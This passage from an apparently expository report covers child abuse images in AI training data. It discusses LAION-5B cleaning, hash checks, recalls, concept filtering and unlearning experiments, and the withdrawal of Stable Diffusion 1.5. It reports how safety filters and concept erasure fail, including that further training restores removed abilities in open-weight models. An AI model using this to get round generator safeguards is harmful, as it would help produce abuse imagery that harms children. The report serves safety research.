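The method is also awkward to repeat. Re-LAION-5B reflects what the hotlines knew in July 2024, and they have added many hashes since. Each new round of cleaning must also remove new harmless entries to hide which ones are suspect. If LAION removed 65 million entries every month, it would lose about 13% of the original dataset in a year. Smaller rounds would preserve more of it but hide the suspect links less well, and less frequent rounds would preserve more but leave those links in circulation for longer.

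The main weakness is that LAION can't make anyone compare their copy with the cleaned version. It withdrew the original in December 2023, took down the copies and derived datasets it knew of, and urged everyone else to delete the dataset or clean it themselves. No cleaned version existed for the next eight months, so a laboratory without access to hash lists could only delete everything or wait. In *LAION and the Challenges of Preventing AI-Generated CSAM*, Gupta (2024) called on everyone working on generative AI to search their servers for affected datasets and for models derived from them. Some researchers have since switched to the cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, for projects such as Re-LAION-Caption 19M, but this doesn't show whether other people still have old copies.

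### Checking that a link still leads to the same file

Cleaning an index also does not guarantee what new users will download, because the picture at a web address can change. Carlini and colleagues recommended that publishers store a cryptographic hash of each picture when they first collect it. The download software can then hash each file it receives and discard any that does not match the stored hash.

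LAION computed its stored hashes after Carlini's team raised the problem. Someone who downloads Re-LAION-5B and checks the hashes will keep only files identical to those LAION compared with the hotlines' lists. The hashes of these files were not on those lists, but the pictures could still be unlawful.

This protection can discard far more data than LAION's extra removals did. Carlini and colleagues compared their original 2018 download of Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million captioned images, with the images at the same links in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had the same hash. Requiring matching hashes would have discarded two thirds of the dataset, mostly because websites had resized, recompressed or otherwise altered the images.

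Documents also change. *RefinedGAW* (2026) reports that when the makers of a German academic text collection tried to download a sample of its PDFs again in August 2026, many of the links failed. Of the files they obtained, 56% were identical to the archived copies. These identical files made up only 23% of the sample.

A perceptual hash would keep more altered copies, but Carlini and colleagues advise against it for this purpose because someone could deliberately make a different picture match. A developer who only wants to keep out known abuse images would do better to compute perceptual hashes of the newly downloaded files and compare them with a current hotline list. This would keep most harmlessly altered files and also catch pictures that a hotline had listed since the dataset's release.

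Stored hashes also have no effect unless people check them. Carlini's team added the check to img2dataset, the program behind about three quarters of the download requests they observed, but only as an option. Two older face datasets came with hashes. For each of them, the team examined the six most popular download scripts and found only one that verified the files.

### Who can use the hash lists

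A developer with a current hash list could screen a dataset before releasing it and would not need most of these measures. LAION was already partnered with the IWF when Thiel published his audit, and it partnered with the Canadian Centre for Child Protection afterwards. In the longer term, LAION wants a joint initiative to make hash lists available to researchers who build datasets from the web.

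Hotlines have reasons to be careful about sharing hash lists. Perceptual hashes can reveal something about the original pictures. Even cryptographic hashes can be misused if someone combines them with a dataset that publishes both hashes and links, so wider access to the lists could recreate the directory problem that LAION tried to avoid.

LAION suggests hiding the hashes of suspect files among a vast number of irrelevant ones, much as it hid the suspect links. The irrelevant hashes would have to come from real pictures on the web, because random codes would never match anything and every match would still point to a suspect file. But everyone who used the list would then delete those pictures too.

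There is a good case for giving more dataset builders access to the hash list, since one laboratory that screens its data before release can prevent hundreds of others from downloading the same abuse images. But not every builder needs a copy. A publisher could send a hotline the hashes of its own files, and the hotline could check them against the list. The hotline would need funding for enough staff and computing power to serve these publishers.

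### Who should hear first

LAION's complaint that it learned of Thiel's findings from the press is based on a custom in computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the people responsible and give them time to fix it before publishing. Thiel confirmed to 404 Media that he had not communicated with LAION before releasing the study, but said he did not intend it as "some kind of gotcha".

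Carlini's team did follow the custom by telling the maintainers of all ten datasets in their study about the problem with changing links, and the maintainers of six then added hashes. But that problem was easier to fix quietly, because adding hashes to an index doesn't expose anything illegal. Quietly deleting the abuse links from LAION's dataset would have created the directory that Thiel feared, and LAION took eight months to release a version that avoided this.

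Private notice would still have helped LAION deal with its index and the websites hosting copies of it, but it would not have reached the laboratories that had already downloaded the pictures. Many of those laboratories could learn of the problem only from a public announcement. Thiel also had some reason to doubt that a private approach would work, because the person who alerted his team had reported being unable to get anyone to act.

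Stanford would nevertheless have lost little by giving a few days' warning. When it published the audit, hotlines were still trying to get the pictures removed from their original websites. In the safest order, hotlines would contact those websites first, and the publisher would then withdraw the index. The researchers could then announce the findings on a fixed date, whether or not the publisher had cooperated.

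### NudeNet and a lost Google account

NudeNet should have been easier to clean because it contained the pictures themselves. But the Canadian Centre for Child Protection says only that the identified images were removed from Academic Torrents, and doesn't mention any recall of copies people had already downloaded. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) reports that Academic Torrents had also carried the face dataset MS-Celeb-1M after its creators took it down.

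Mark Russo, an independent developer, downloaded NudeNet to test an app he was building that detects nudity on a user's own device. He unpacked the dataset into his Google Drive, and on 31 July 2025 Google suspended his account because the files included abuse material. He lost his email and the services that ran his apps. Russo reported the dataset to NCMEC and the Canadian Centre, and his tip prompted the Centre's audit, according to 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data*.

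Google rejected two appeals, although Russo explained where the pictures had come from. It reinstated the account only after 404 Media asked about the case. A spokesperson confirmed that Google had found CSAM in the account and said the company should have recognised during its review that the upload was not malicious.

Google's scanner found the abuse images only because Russo had put his copy on a platform that checks files. A copy on a university's own server would probably have gone unnoticed. Google's treatment of him could also discourage others from checking their copies, since the person who finds the images may be the first to be penalized. A hotline could reduce that risk by taking researchers' reports of contaminated datasets, and platforms could have a reviewer consider those reports before closing an account.

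### Screening before release and recall afterwards

Before releasing a dataset, its publisher usually has every picture, even if it plans to publish only the links. It can compute perceptual hashes, remove the matches and report the confirmed ones without creating a public record of what it removed. After release, the publisher has to find everyone with a copy, give them a safe way to identify the matching files and persuade them to delete those files.

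Even a very good response leaves some copies uncleaned. If 100 laboratories have a dataset and each has a 95% chance of cleaning its copy, about five will probably fail. If they act independently, the chance that all 100 succeed is less than 1%.

Gupta wants the field to adopt a standard process for building web-scale datasets, with checks for harmful material that others can verify. Academic conferences could require this before accepting a paper. According to Gupta, ethics reviewers at NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that gave LAION-5B an award, recommended accepting the paper partly because they expected the dataset to circulate anyway. They were probably right, but if NeurIPS had made better checks a condition of acceptance, LAION might still have screened the images against a hotline's hashes before thousands of people could use the links.

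Recalls will still be needed after screening, because hotlines will later list some pictures that nobody recognised at release. A publisher can prepare by numbering its versions, storing perceptual hashes while it still has the pictures, and keeping contact details for everyone who downloads the data. LAION has no record of the affiliations of people who downloaded the original LAION-5B, but it now asks for this information before giving access to Re-LAION-5B, which could help it reach users the next time it has to remove something.

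## Why removing files does not remove an ability

Deleting a listed picture from a training corpus stops a model from copying that picture, but the model may still produce a new one like it. Image generators can reproduce particular training pictures (memorisation) and can combine subjects learned from separate pictures (composition). The fourth premise, that what a model can do depends on the listed files, holds for memorisation but fails for composition.

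### Copying a training picture

*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) measured memorisation in Stable Diffusion. The researchers took the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in the model's training data and generated 500 images for each, 175 million in all. They counted a picture as memorised only if the model produced a near-identical copy, and found 109, or about one in 3,200. The model copied pictures most often when the training data held at least 100 versions of them. The researchers found no copies when they tried 10,000 unusual pictures instead.

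Google's Imagen, a larger model, copied more. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data. Duplication greatly raises the risk of copying, but Imagen also reproduced three pictures that occurred only once.

Models trained on large collections copy little, partly because copying starts later in training. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained small generators on up to 32,768 photographs of faces. The models began to make good new faces after about the same amount of training, whatever the size of the collection. Copying began later, and the delay grew in proportion to the number of photographs. A developer who stops training between these two points gets a model that makes new faces without copying the photographs. This works less well for a heavily duplicated picture, because the model trains on it far more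 often than on the others.

Hash matching suits this problem well. The most widely circulated abuse pictures are the most likely to be on a hotline's list and to have many copies in a web crawl, and a perceptual hash can find the resized copies too. Reducing memorisation in a finished model is less certain to work. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026) describes a method that made Stable Diffusion 2.1's images 25% less similar to memorised pictures than the best earlier method did, but some resemblance remained, and the images matched users' requests slightly less closely.

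### Making something new from familiar parts

If a hash list contained every existing picture of an avocado-shaped chair, a developer could delete every match from the training data. A model trained on the remaining pictures could not copy the deleted ones. But the data would still contain many pictures of chairs and of avocados, and image generators can combine the two without having seen an avocado chair.

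Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied this ability in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, using simple shapes so that they knew exactly what the model had seen. Each picture showed a circle or a triangle, in red or blue, large or small, which gives eight combinations. They trained a model on some of the combinations and tested it on the others. With enough training, it could draw combinations that were absent from its data. Deleting every picture of a small blue triangle, for example, would not have stopped the model from drawing one.

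The model has to get every part of a combination right, so the probabilities multiply. If it gets shape, colour and size each right half the time, it gets all three right only 12.5% of the time. At 90% each, that rises to 73%. The ability to combine subjects can therefore seem to appear suddenly, late in training, although the separate skills have improved steadily. The ability took much longer to appear when one of the parts was rare in the training data.

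Composition can also fail. Stable Diffusion 2.1 could draw lizards in unusual colours but struggled with pandas, often changing the background or lighting instead of the animal. Okawa and colleagues suspect that its training data contained no pandas in different colours. They also warn against applying their results from simple shapes directly to large commercial models. Their experiment therefore shows that composition can happen, but does not predict which combinations a given model will manage.

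Abuse material combines subjects that are each common in lawful pictures. For this reason, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* that removing only the abuse material from a corpus is not enough. A hash list gives a developer no control over such combinations because it identifies files, not subjects.

### What the abuse images in LAION-5B contributed

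Thiel audited LAION-5B to find out how much abuse images had contributed to training. He showed that the dataset contained such images, but not how they affected any model. Six months earlier, *Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023) had reported that people were already producing abuse material with the same open-source models and techniques used to make realistic adult content. Composition and further training could explain much of that misuse even if LAION-5B had contained no abuse images.

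In his audit report, Thiel wrote that the presence of the abuse images "likely does still exert influence", according to 404 Media. He did not claim that the images drastically changed what models could produce, beyond their ability to combine subjects. He was also concerned that repeated copies of the same picture could reinforce images of specific victims.

In a case study from the Partnership on AI (2024), a group of companies and non-profits, Thorn named two problems with the training data of an early version of Stable Diffusion. The first, which is the only one a hash list can remedy, was the presence of abuse images. The second was that the data mixed sexually explicit pictures of adults with harmless pictures of children.

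Few of the known images seem to have been at high risk of memorisation, because the 2,236 links LAION removed could include at most 22 pictures with 100 copies each. Learning a particular person's likeness also seems to take many pictures. *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2024) estimated that three generators needed 200 to 600 images of a face or an art style to imitate it. At 200 pictures per child, the removed links could cover at most 11 children. Both limits are rough, because LAION's search was incomplete and a model could also learn a child's face from lawful photographs.

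Researchers cannot train two otherwise identical models, one with the abuse images and one without, and compare what they produce, because both the training and the test would be illegal. Outsiders also cannot establish whether Stable Diffusion was trained on any of the images Thiel found, or on which ones. The images may have made some models worse, but the evidence does not show by how much.

### Removing a whole subject

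A developer who wants to limit a model's ability to combine concepts has to remove every example of one of those concepts from the training data. This is called concept filtering, and it needs software that recognises what a picture shows.

To prevent a model from combining children with sexual content, the developer could remove either subject from the training data. Child-safety organisations recommend keeping pictures of children out of datasets that contain adult sexual content, and several large companies have pledged to do so.

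Stability AI scored each training picture for Stable Diffusion 2 on how likely it was to be sexually explicit, and left out those with high scores. Creţu and colleagues report that researchers later found the resulting models could still generate sexually explicit images. They describe the filtering as heuristic, meaning that it followed a rule of thumb without a precise definition of sexual content or a test of what remained. Anyone who disliked the filtered version could also keep using an earlier one, because the weights of earlier versions were already public.

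Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test of filtering in *No Safe Dose*. They trained the same image generator several times, varying the share of training pictures that a classifier had labelled unsafe for showing violence, nudity, weapons or similar subjects. They did not use illegal material. They then gave each model 9,000 requests meant to draw out unsafe images and 1,000 ordinary ones.

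| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe images from risky requests | Unsafe images from ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering helped against people trying to misuse the model, and standard measures of image quality did not get worse. But the model trained without any pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe images for nearly one in five risky requests. Unsafe pictures that the labelling missed explain only part of this. When the researchers removed everything that any of four classifiers flagged as unsafe, the rate across all requests fell only from 16.6% to 13.6%. They conclude that the model could probably compose unsafe images from individually safe ones.

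The share of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe pictures led to more unsafe output in a collection of one million than in one of nearly eight million. The known abuse images in LAION-5B made up a share about 30,000 times smaller than the 1.2% in the table, which suggests a small overall effect. But the researchers did not test shares close to that, and an average over many subjects could hide an effect on one of them.

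Filtering had the clearest effect on sexual content and nudity, while hateful images and self-harm showed no consistent trend. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas judging whether a scene is humiliating depends more on context. This supports filtering explicit pictures, but Creţu and colleagues point out that "sexually explicit conduct" is hard to define well enough to build a reliable filter.

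### Removing children from the training data

Creţu and colleagues tested the other option, removing every picture of a child. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods of detecting children from the picture, the caption or both, using two hand-labelled sets of pictures. The researchers counted paintings and partial views of a child as well as photographs.

The best method found 94% of the pictures of children but also flagged 35% of the pictures without children, so nearly two thirds of its flags were wrong. If 7% of the 2.32 billion English entries in LAION-5B showed children, as in one of the study's datasets, this method would miss about 10 million of them.

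A detector that misses 6% of the pictures of children would leave far more than a model is likely to need. To leave no more than 600, the upper end of the range in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, it could miss only about one in 270,000. That range comes from individual faces and art styles, so it may not apply to a subject as broad as children, but with a 6% miss rate the number left would still exceed any plausible threshold for learning the subject.

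The researchers then trained image generators from scratch on two public datasets, one with 2.3 million pictures and the other with 34.3 million. For each dataset, they trained one model on all the pictures and another on what remained after filtering, and kept everything else as similar as possible. The filter removed about 27% of each dataset. They estimated that it left about 9,800 pictures of children in the smaller dataset and 519,000 in the larger.

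The researchers could not lawfully or ethically test whether the models would produce abuse material, so they used images of a child wearing glasses as a stand-in. Like abuse material, these images combine a child with a second feature that changes how the child looks. Human raters judged whether each generated image showed a child wearing glasses, how old the child seemed and whether the image looked like a photograph.

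Filtering made the raters less confident that the images showed what the researchers had asked for. But the filtered models needed at most 12 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, only a few more than the unfiltered models. Those trained on the larger dataset needed nine, or seven with automated help. The researchers expect models trained on billions of pictures to need even fewer, because the same filter would leave more pictures of children in the data.

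The children in the filtered models' images also looked older, with their average apparent age rising from about seven and a half to around 14 or 15. Raters may have mistaken some young adults for children, and the researchers counted an image as a success if the rater was even slightly confident. Producing an image of an unmistakable child could therefore take more than 12 attempts.

Filtering also affected harmless subjects that often appear with children. With the larger dataset, where every picture contained a face, the filtered model became worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because most people in playground pictures are children. Generated pictures of mothers looked older with both datasets, and those of women looked more like paintings than photographs with the larger one. A filter with fewer false positives corrected some of these changes but caused others, including worse pictures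 of playgrounds with the smaller dataset. A standard measure of overall image quality barely changed, so a developer who checked only that measure would probably have missed these effects.

Further training undid most of the protection in open-weight models, and a separate experiment suggested that even a perfect filter would not prevent this. The researchers chose a cartoon character that first appeared after the model was trained, so the training data could not have included it. They never managed to produce the character before further training. Perfect filtering might therefore protect a model that stays on a company's own servers, but no existing detector is close to perfect.

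### How many attempts count as safe

Creţu and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of attempts someone would need. If a single attempt succeeds with probability r, it fails with probability 1 − r, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup>. The measure is the smallest n for which

1 − (1 − r)<sup>n</sup> ≥ α,

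where α is the chosen chance of success, here 0.95.

If one attempt in four succeeds (r = 0.25), ten attempts give a 94.4% chance of at least one success and eleven give 95.8%, so reaching 95% takes 11 attempts. If one in a thousand succeeds (r = 0.001), it takes 2,995. The study's result of 12 attempts means that between 22% and 24% of attempts succeeded.

A filter that raised the number of attempts needed from 12 to 2,995 would be a great improvement, but its value would depend on where the model runs. If it runs on a company's servers, the company has many chances to notice and stop someone making thousands of suspicious requests. On a private computer, nobody monitors the requests, and each attempt takes seconds. The researchers argue that even a high number cannot prove a defence sufficient against a determined offender, although a low number can prove it inadequate.

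The measure also depends on the stand-in, because the real illegal combination is more complex than adding glasses to a face and might be harder for a model to produce. The experiment does not isolate composition either. Some of the children the filter missed were probably wearing glasses, so the filtered models may have been trained on the combination itself. The study is strong evidence that current filters leave too many pictures of children behind, but weaker evidence about what a model could compose if they left none.

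### Why filtering has worked better elsewhere

An early OpenAI experiment had a more encouraging result. For *GLIDE* (2021), Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues removed pictures of people, along with some violent images and hate symbols, from a training set of several hundred million images. They trained a small model on the rest and could not get it to produce recognisable people. They also compared its output for 30,000 training captions with the original pictures and found no faithful copies among the closest matches they inspected.

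The filter removed images of people in general, not just children, so the model had almost no adults from which to work out what a younger person looks like. The model was also small, which may have kept it from learning much from the few people the filter missed. It could not draw people at all, a limitation few users today would accept. Even then, some recognisable facial expressions returned when the researchers paired it with a separate model trained on unfiltered data.

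The best recent evidence for filtering comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the models' training data. Their stricter filter discarded 8% to 10% of documents, and the models showed no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models also withstood 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, more than ten times as much as models given safeguards only after training.

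O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works on precise knowledge but not on general tendencies. A fact about a particular virus may appear in only a few documents, and a model that has never read them cannot easily work it out. A tendency such as rudeness needs no specialised knowledge and can arise from many kinds of text. This would explain why other teams that filtered toxic text got no lasting protection.

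Most image composition seems closer to the second case. To generate a picture of a child wearing glasses, a model needs only two familiar subjects and a general ability to combine them, not a rare fact. Data for further training is also easier to find, because pictures of everyday subjects are free and plentiful. For technical knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues expect the cost of good documents to slow down anyone trying to restore what is missing, and note that the public collection they used, with its tests, cost more than $200,000 to make.

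How the models were built may also matter. Image generators usually rely on a separate text encoder, which turns the user's words into numbers that guide the image. As is common, Creţu and colleagues reused an encoder that someone else had trained on unfiltered data, so their filtered models still had a component that had learned about children. By contrast, O'Brien and colleagues trained their language models entirely from scratch. In Friedrich and colleagues' experiment, a text encoder designed for safety cut unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6% with the same training pictures, which suggests that the encoder matters but is only part of the explanation.

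The studies also tested different things. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers to technical questions, where a model without the knowledge can only guess, while Creţu and colleagues asked people whether an image looked right. Partial knowledge of a fact usually produces a wrong answer, whereas a picture can be rough and still show a child. The filtered language models also did well when the question included the missing information, so filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to use it.

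### The case for filtering anyway

Deleting listed files from a corpus is still worthwhile. The children in those pictures have an interest in nobody using the pictures to build a product, whatever effect the pictures have on it. Deletion also keeps a model from becoming a new way for old pictures of abuse to circulate.

Concept filtering is a harder decision because it has real drawbacks and only partial benefits. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering images of children out of training data offer limited protection for closed models and none for open-weight ones. Friedrich and colleagues are more favourable to filtering in general, pointing out that changes to the training data are comparatively durable because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safety checks. But their own filtered model lost much of its advantage after further training on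 a small set of entirely safe pictures, and its rate of unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%.

The case for filtering is stronger for a company that keeps its model on its own servers. When filtering forces users to make more attempts, the company has more requests it can block or investigate, and users cannot retrain the model unless the company lets them. A developer who plans to release the weights can still reduce casual misuse by filtering explicit pictures, and loses little if the product doesn't need to generate them.

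## Correcting or recalling a trained model

The fifth premise is that correcting or recalling a trained model is as easy as deleting a picture from a server. Correcting a model means changing its weights to remove the unwanted part, and recalling it means taking it out of use. Researchers have worked on correction for about a decade. Recall depends mostly on who has a copy of the weights.

### What each method promises

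Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned from certain data. Much of the early interest came from European privacy law, which lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Deleting a customer's photo from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it.

The surest method is to remove the data from the corpus and train a new model from scratch, which researchers call exact unlearning. Training involves chance, such as the order in which the software processes the images, so one corpus can produce many slightly different models. Unlearning is therefore exact if it is as likely to produce any given model as training from scratch without the data.

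Retraining a large model is expensive, and developers would have to do it repeatedly because hash lists keep growing. The IWF's list grew by about 870 files a day in 2025. A developer could save up a year's additions and retrain once, but might then spend most of that year offering a model that had learned from known abuse images. Some methods cut the cost by organising the training so that the developer has to repeat only part of it. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers can't apply these methods to an existing model unless they planned for them before training it.

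Approximate unlearning adjusts the weights of the existing model to bring it close to what retraining would have produced. One common definition of "close" uses two small numbers, ε and δ. For every set S of possible results,

Pr[corrected model is in S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[retrained model is in S] + δ,

and the same must hold with the two models swapped. Suppose ε is 0.1, δ is 0, and 1% of retrained models would be able to reproduce a certain picture. The chance that the corrected model can reproduce it must then be between about 0.9% and 1.1%. The definition guarantees that the two models are alike, not that the picture never appears. Most methods with such proofs also apply to simpler models than image generators.

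Concept erasure changes a trained image generator so that it no longer produces a given subject, such as a cartoon character. The developer names the subject and doesn't need to know which training pictures showed it. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) sort the methods into three groups. Some train the model further, some calculate a single change to the weights, and some leave the weights alone and steer the model while it makes an image. Steering offers little protection once the weights are public, because users can run the model with software that leaves it out.

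| Method | What the developer does | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unlearning | Trains a new model without the listed files | The files have no influence on the new model |
| Approximate unlearning | Adjusts the existing weights | The model is close to one trained without the files |
| Concept erasure | Adjusts the weights or steers the model as it works | The model rarely or never produces the subject |

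### A file's influence and a model's ability

Bogen and colleagues argue that people often confuse removing data from a model with suppressing what the model produces. Retraining without a file removes its influence, but the new model may still produce something similar from what it learned elsewhere. Suppressing a subject may make it much rarer in the output while leaving the influence of the original files in the weights.

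CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, can draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of the character, but it did contain people's own photographs with Mickey in them. If Disney had a hash list of all its official artwork, checking the training data against it might find no matches.

The same applies to abuse material, which a generator may be able to compose from lawful pictures. Bogen and colleagues write that removing such material from training data may be necessary but is not sufficient. Retraining a generator without the listed files would fully meet the definition of unlearning, even if the generator could still produce new abuse images.

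Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, propose reserving the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim to match a model retrained without specified data. They write about language models, where many tests count a model as having forgotten something if it fails to give the expected answer. A model that refuses to answer can pass such a test. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on worked mathematics solutions without permission and later has to make the model unlearn them. The model might refuse to answer those problems but keep the general skill it gained from them, which a model retrained without the solutions would lack.

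One objection is that retraining a large model just for comparison is too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that researchers can use a substitute, such as a smaller retrained model, if they disclose it, or call their goal something other than unlearning. They would also accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each has a suitable test. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, similarly distinguishes methods intended to remove information from those intended to suppress it.

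The distinction matters more for abuse images than for most material because there are good reasons to want both removal, for the sake of the children in the pictures, and suppression, to prevent new images. Bogen and colleagues suspect that most people who ask for unlearning really want suppression. If a regulator ordered a company to "unlearn" abuse material without specifying removal or suppression, the company could comply without making its model any safer.

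### How well erasure works in image generators

The broadest recent tests use lawful subjects. In *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied seven erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 33 subjects: ten celebrities, ten art styles, ten examples of intellectual property such as cartoon characters, and three kinds of unsafe content. They gave the models about 10,000 requests for each subject and measured how often that subject appeared.

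| Type of subject | Before erasure | After the most thorough method | After the least thorough method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 62.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Art styles | 63.8% | 3.8% | 41.3% |
| Intellectual property | 68.3% | 2.6% | 34.9% |
| Unsafe content | 64.7% | 27.2% | 60.3% |

Erasure worked very well for celebrities and poorly for unsafe content, which still appeared in more than a quarter of images after the most thorough method. The researchers suspect that unsafe content is harder to erase because so many different words relate to it. Violence, for example, can take many forms, while a celebrity has one face and usually one name. Abuse material is probably more like unsafe content than like celebrities in this respect. The software that recognised characters and styles was right only about 83% of the time, so small differences between methods mean little, but its errors can't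 explain the large gap between celebrities and unsafe content.

All but one of the erasure methods took less than three hours on a single graphics processor, but they also damaged subjects they were not meant to erase. Before Moon and colleagues erased the yellow cartoon character Pikachu, eight out of ten images requested as bananas showed a banana. Afterwards, between one and six did, depending on the method. Ten images are too few to compare the methods precisely, but the number of bananas fell with every method.

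Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on 206 subjects and found similar damage. After erasing bicycles, for example, the models had trouble drawing motorbikes. The original model could draw about 94% of the other everyday objects tested, whether or not they resembled the erased one. After one of the stronger methods, it could draw 91.6% of randomly chosen objects but only 79.4% of those resembling the erased one. An attempt to erase sexual images of children could likewise damage a model's ability to produce ordinary pictures of children.

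The altered models mostly kept their image quality in these tests, but they took up to eight times as long to make an image, and some became more biased towards men or white people. None of the five methods eliminated a subject completely. Erased subjects can also return after ordinary further training, according to *Unstable Unlearning* (2024).

Comparing results across studies is difficult because researchers use different requests, measures and settings. *eval-unlearn* addresses this with free software that tests twelve erasure methods on the same nine measures. Its first public comparison covers nudity, and nearly all the methods start from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022. Using the same starting model makes the comparison fairer, but the results may not predict how well the methods would work on newer generators.

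### Checking an ability without a list

After deleting files from a server, a company can check what remains against the hash list. There is no equivalent list for checking whether a model can still generate an unwanted subject. Such a list would have to include every request that might lead to that subject and every image that might result, so testers can only try a sample.

If a tester gives an altered model 1,000 randomly chosen requests and the erased subject never appears, the tester can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than three requests in 1,000. This is because a model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)<sup>1000</sup> chance of passing the test, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. On a service that handles a million such requests, a failure rate just below that could still produce almost 3,000 unwanted images. The calculation also assumes that users make the same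 kinds of requests as the tester, which people trying to misuse the model will not do.

The result of a test that imitates misuse depends heavily on how hard the tester tries, so a low failure rate shows only that one search found few failures. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) examined three models altered to stop producing sexual content. All three had a failure rate of 0% in the smallest test. In a test a hundred times larger, their average failure rates were between 8% and 65%, and still rising.

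The same researchers propose a certificate that gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at a chosen level of confidence. Their software samples from a defined range of inputs related to the subject, then adds a margin for chance and for mistakes by the classifiers that judge the results. Across six erasure methods, the certified limits were on average 16.2% higher than the usual test scores. The certified limit is less likely to understate failures, but it applies only to the range of inputs the tester defined. For abuse material, testing would also mean trying to produce illegal images.

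Checking whether a file's influence has gone is a separate problem. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey, describes three roles: a data owner who requests removal, a provider who changes the model, and an auditor who checks the result. The auditor can examine the model's outputs or its internal parameters. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate methods left the information recoverable within the model, even when output tests suggested success.

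Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, conclude that no existing method of checking is both accurate and widely usable. They propose a method that compares how the old and new models process the forgotten data internally. It averaged 98.9% accuracy in one group of tests and 94.9% in another, but those tests used models that classify pictures, not models that generate them. The auditor also needs the forgotten data, so for abuse images, only a hotline or another body with permission to hold them could do the audit. The developer would have to keep the old model until the audit was finished.

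### Recognising a model after someone changes it

If a developer can't correct a model, the alternative is to stop people from using it. A host such as Hugging Face could use a cryptographic hash of the weights to block exact copies of a banned model, even renamed ones, but this wouldn't catch copies whose weights had been changed.

People routinely convert a model's weights to other file formats or store each number in two bytes instead of four, which halves the file size and barely affects the images. They also train models further on their own pictures or blend two models into one. Each version has its own hash, so the host would have to find and list every one, even if they all had the same abilities.

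Researchers are working on something closer to a perceptual hash for models. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) starts from the observation that further training usually changes a model only slightly. The test gives two language models the same varied prompts, counts how often their outputs agree, and checks whether they agree more often than unrelated models do. No fixed percentage of matching outputs can prove that one model comes from another, because unrelated models sometimes agree too and heavy further training can reduce the agreement between related ones.

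Even a fairly accurate test could produce many false accusations on a large site. Suppose a host has a million models, of which 5,000 derive from a banned one. A test that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce 4,500 correct flags and 9,950 false ones, so only about 31% of its flags would be correct. These figures are invented, and the language-model research doesn't establish what the error rates would be for image generators.

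A better test would still show only what a model was derived from, not what it can do. It would flag a version that someone had retrained to draw only maps, and miss a model from another family that could produce abuse material. Reviewers would therefore need to judge what each flagged model can do, which again raises the problem of testing an ability without a list.

### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

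The best-known attempt to withdraw a public image generator involves Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the AI company Runway released in 2022 with funding from Stability AI. Stanford's researchers identified it as the most popular model for generating explicit imagery and wanted its distribution to end. In August 2024, when LAION released its cleaned dataset, Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce child abuse imagery, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

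The word "tainted" combines the complaint that the model may have learned from abuse images, which remains unproven, with the complaint that it can produce them. The second would be a reason to withdraw the model even if its training data had contained no abuse images.

Runway removed the model from its Hugging Face page that same week, about eight months after Stanford published the audit. In a statement quoted by ABC News, the company described the removal as a "planned deprecation of research models and code" that it was no longer actively maintaining. It did not present the removal as a safety measure.

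Runway's removal of the original page did not end distribution of Stable Diffusion 1.5. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5* page belongs to a community group that hosts what it calls "legacy deprecated" Stable Diffusion models. The group last updated its copy on 7 September 2024, little more than a week after the removal. The page has shown 2.36 million downloads, though one person or program can download a model many times.

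A hash could have identified any unchanged copies of Runway's file, so the technical limits of hashing don't fully explain why the model stayed available. Runway had only retired its own copy, and a host has no reason to reject a matching file unless it has banned the model.

The model also remains useful for legitimate work, including research on making generators safer. Moon and colleagues used it in their tests of erasure. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) still used a benchmark that begins by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a set of stylised pictures. Fine-tuning creates a derived model whose hash would not match the original's. A complete recall would have to include such models too, and researchers would lose a common point of comparison.

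### What model hosts do

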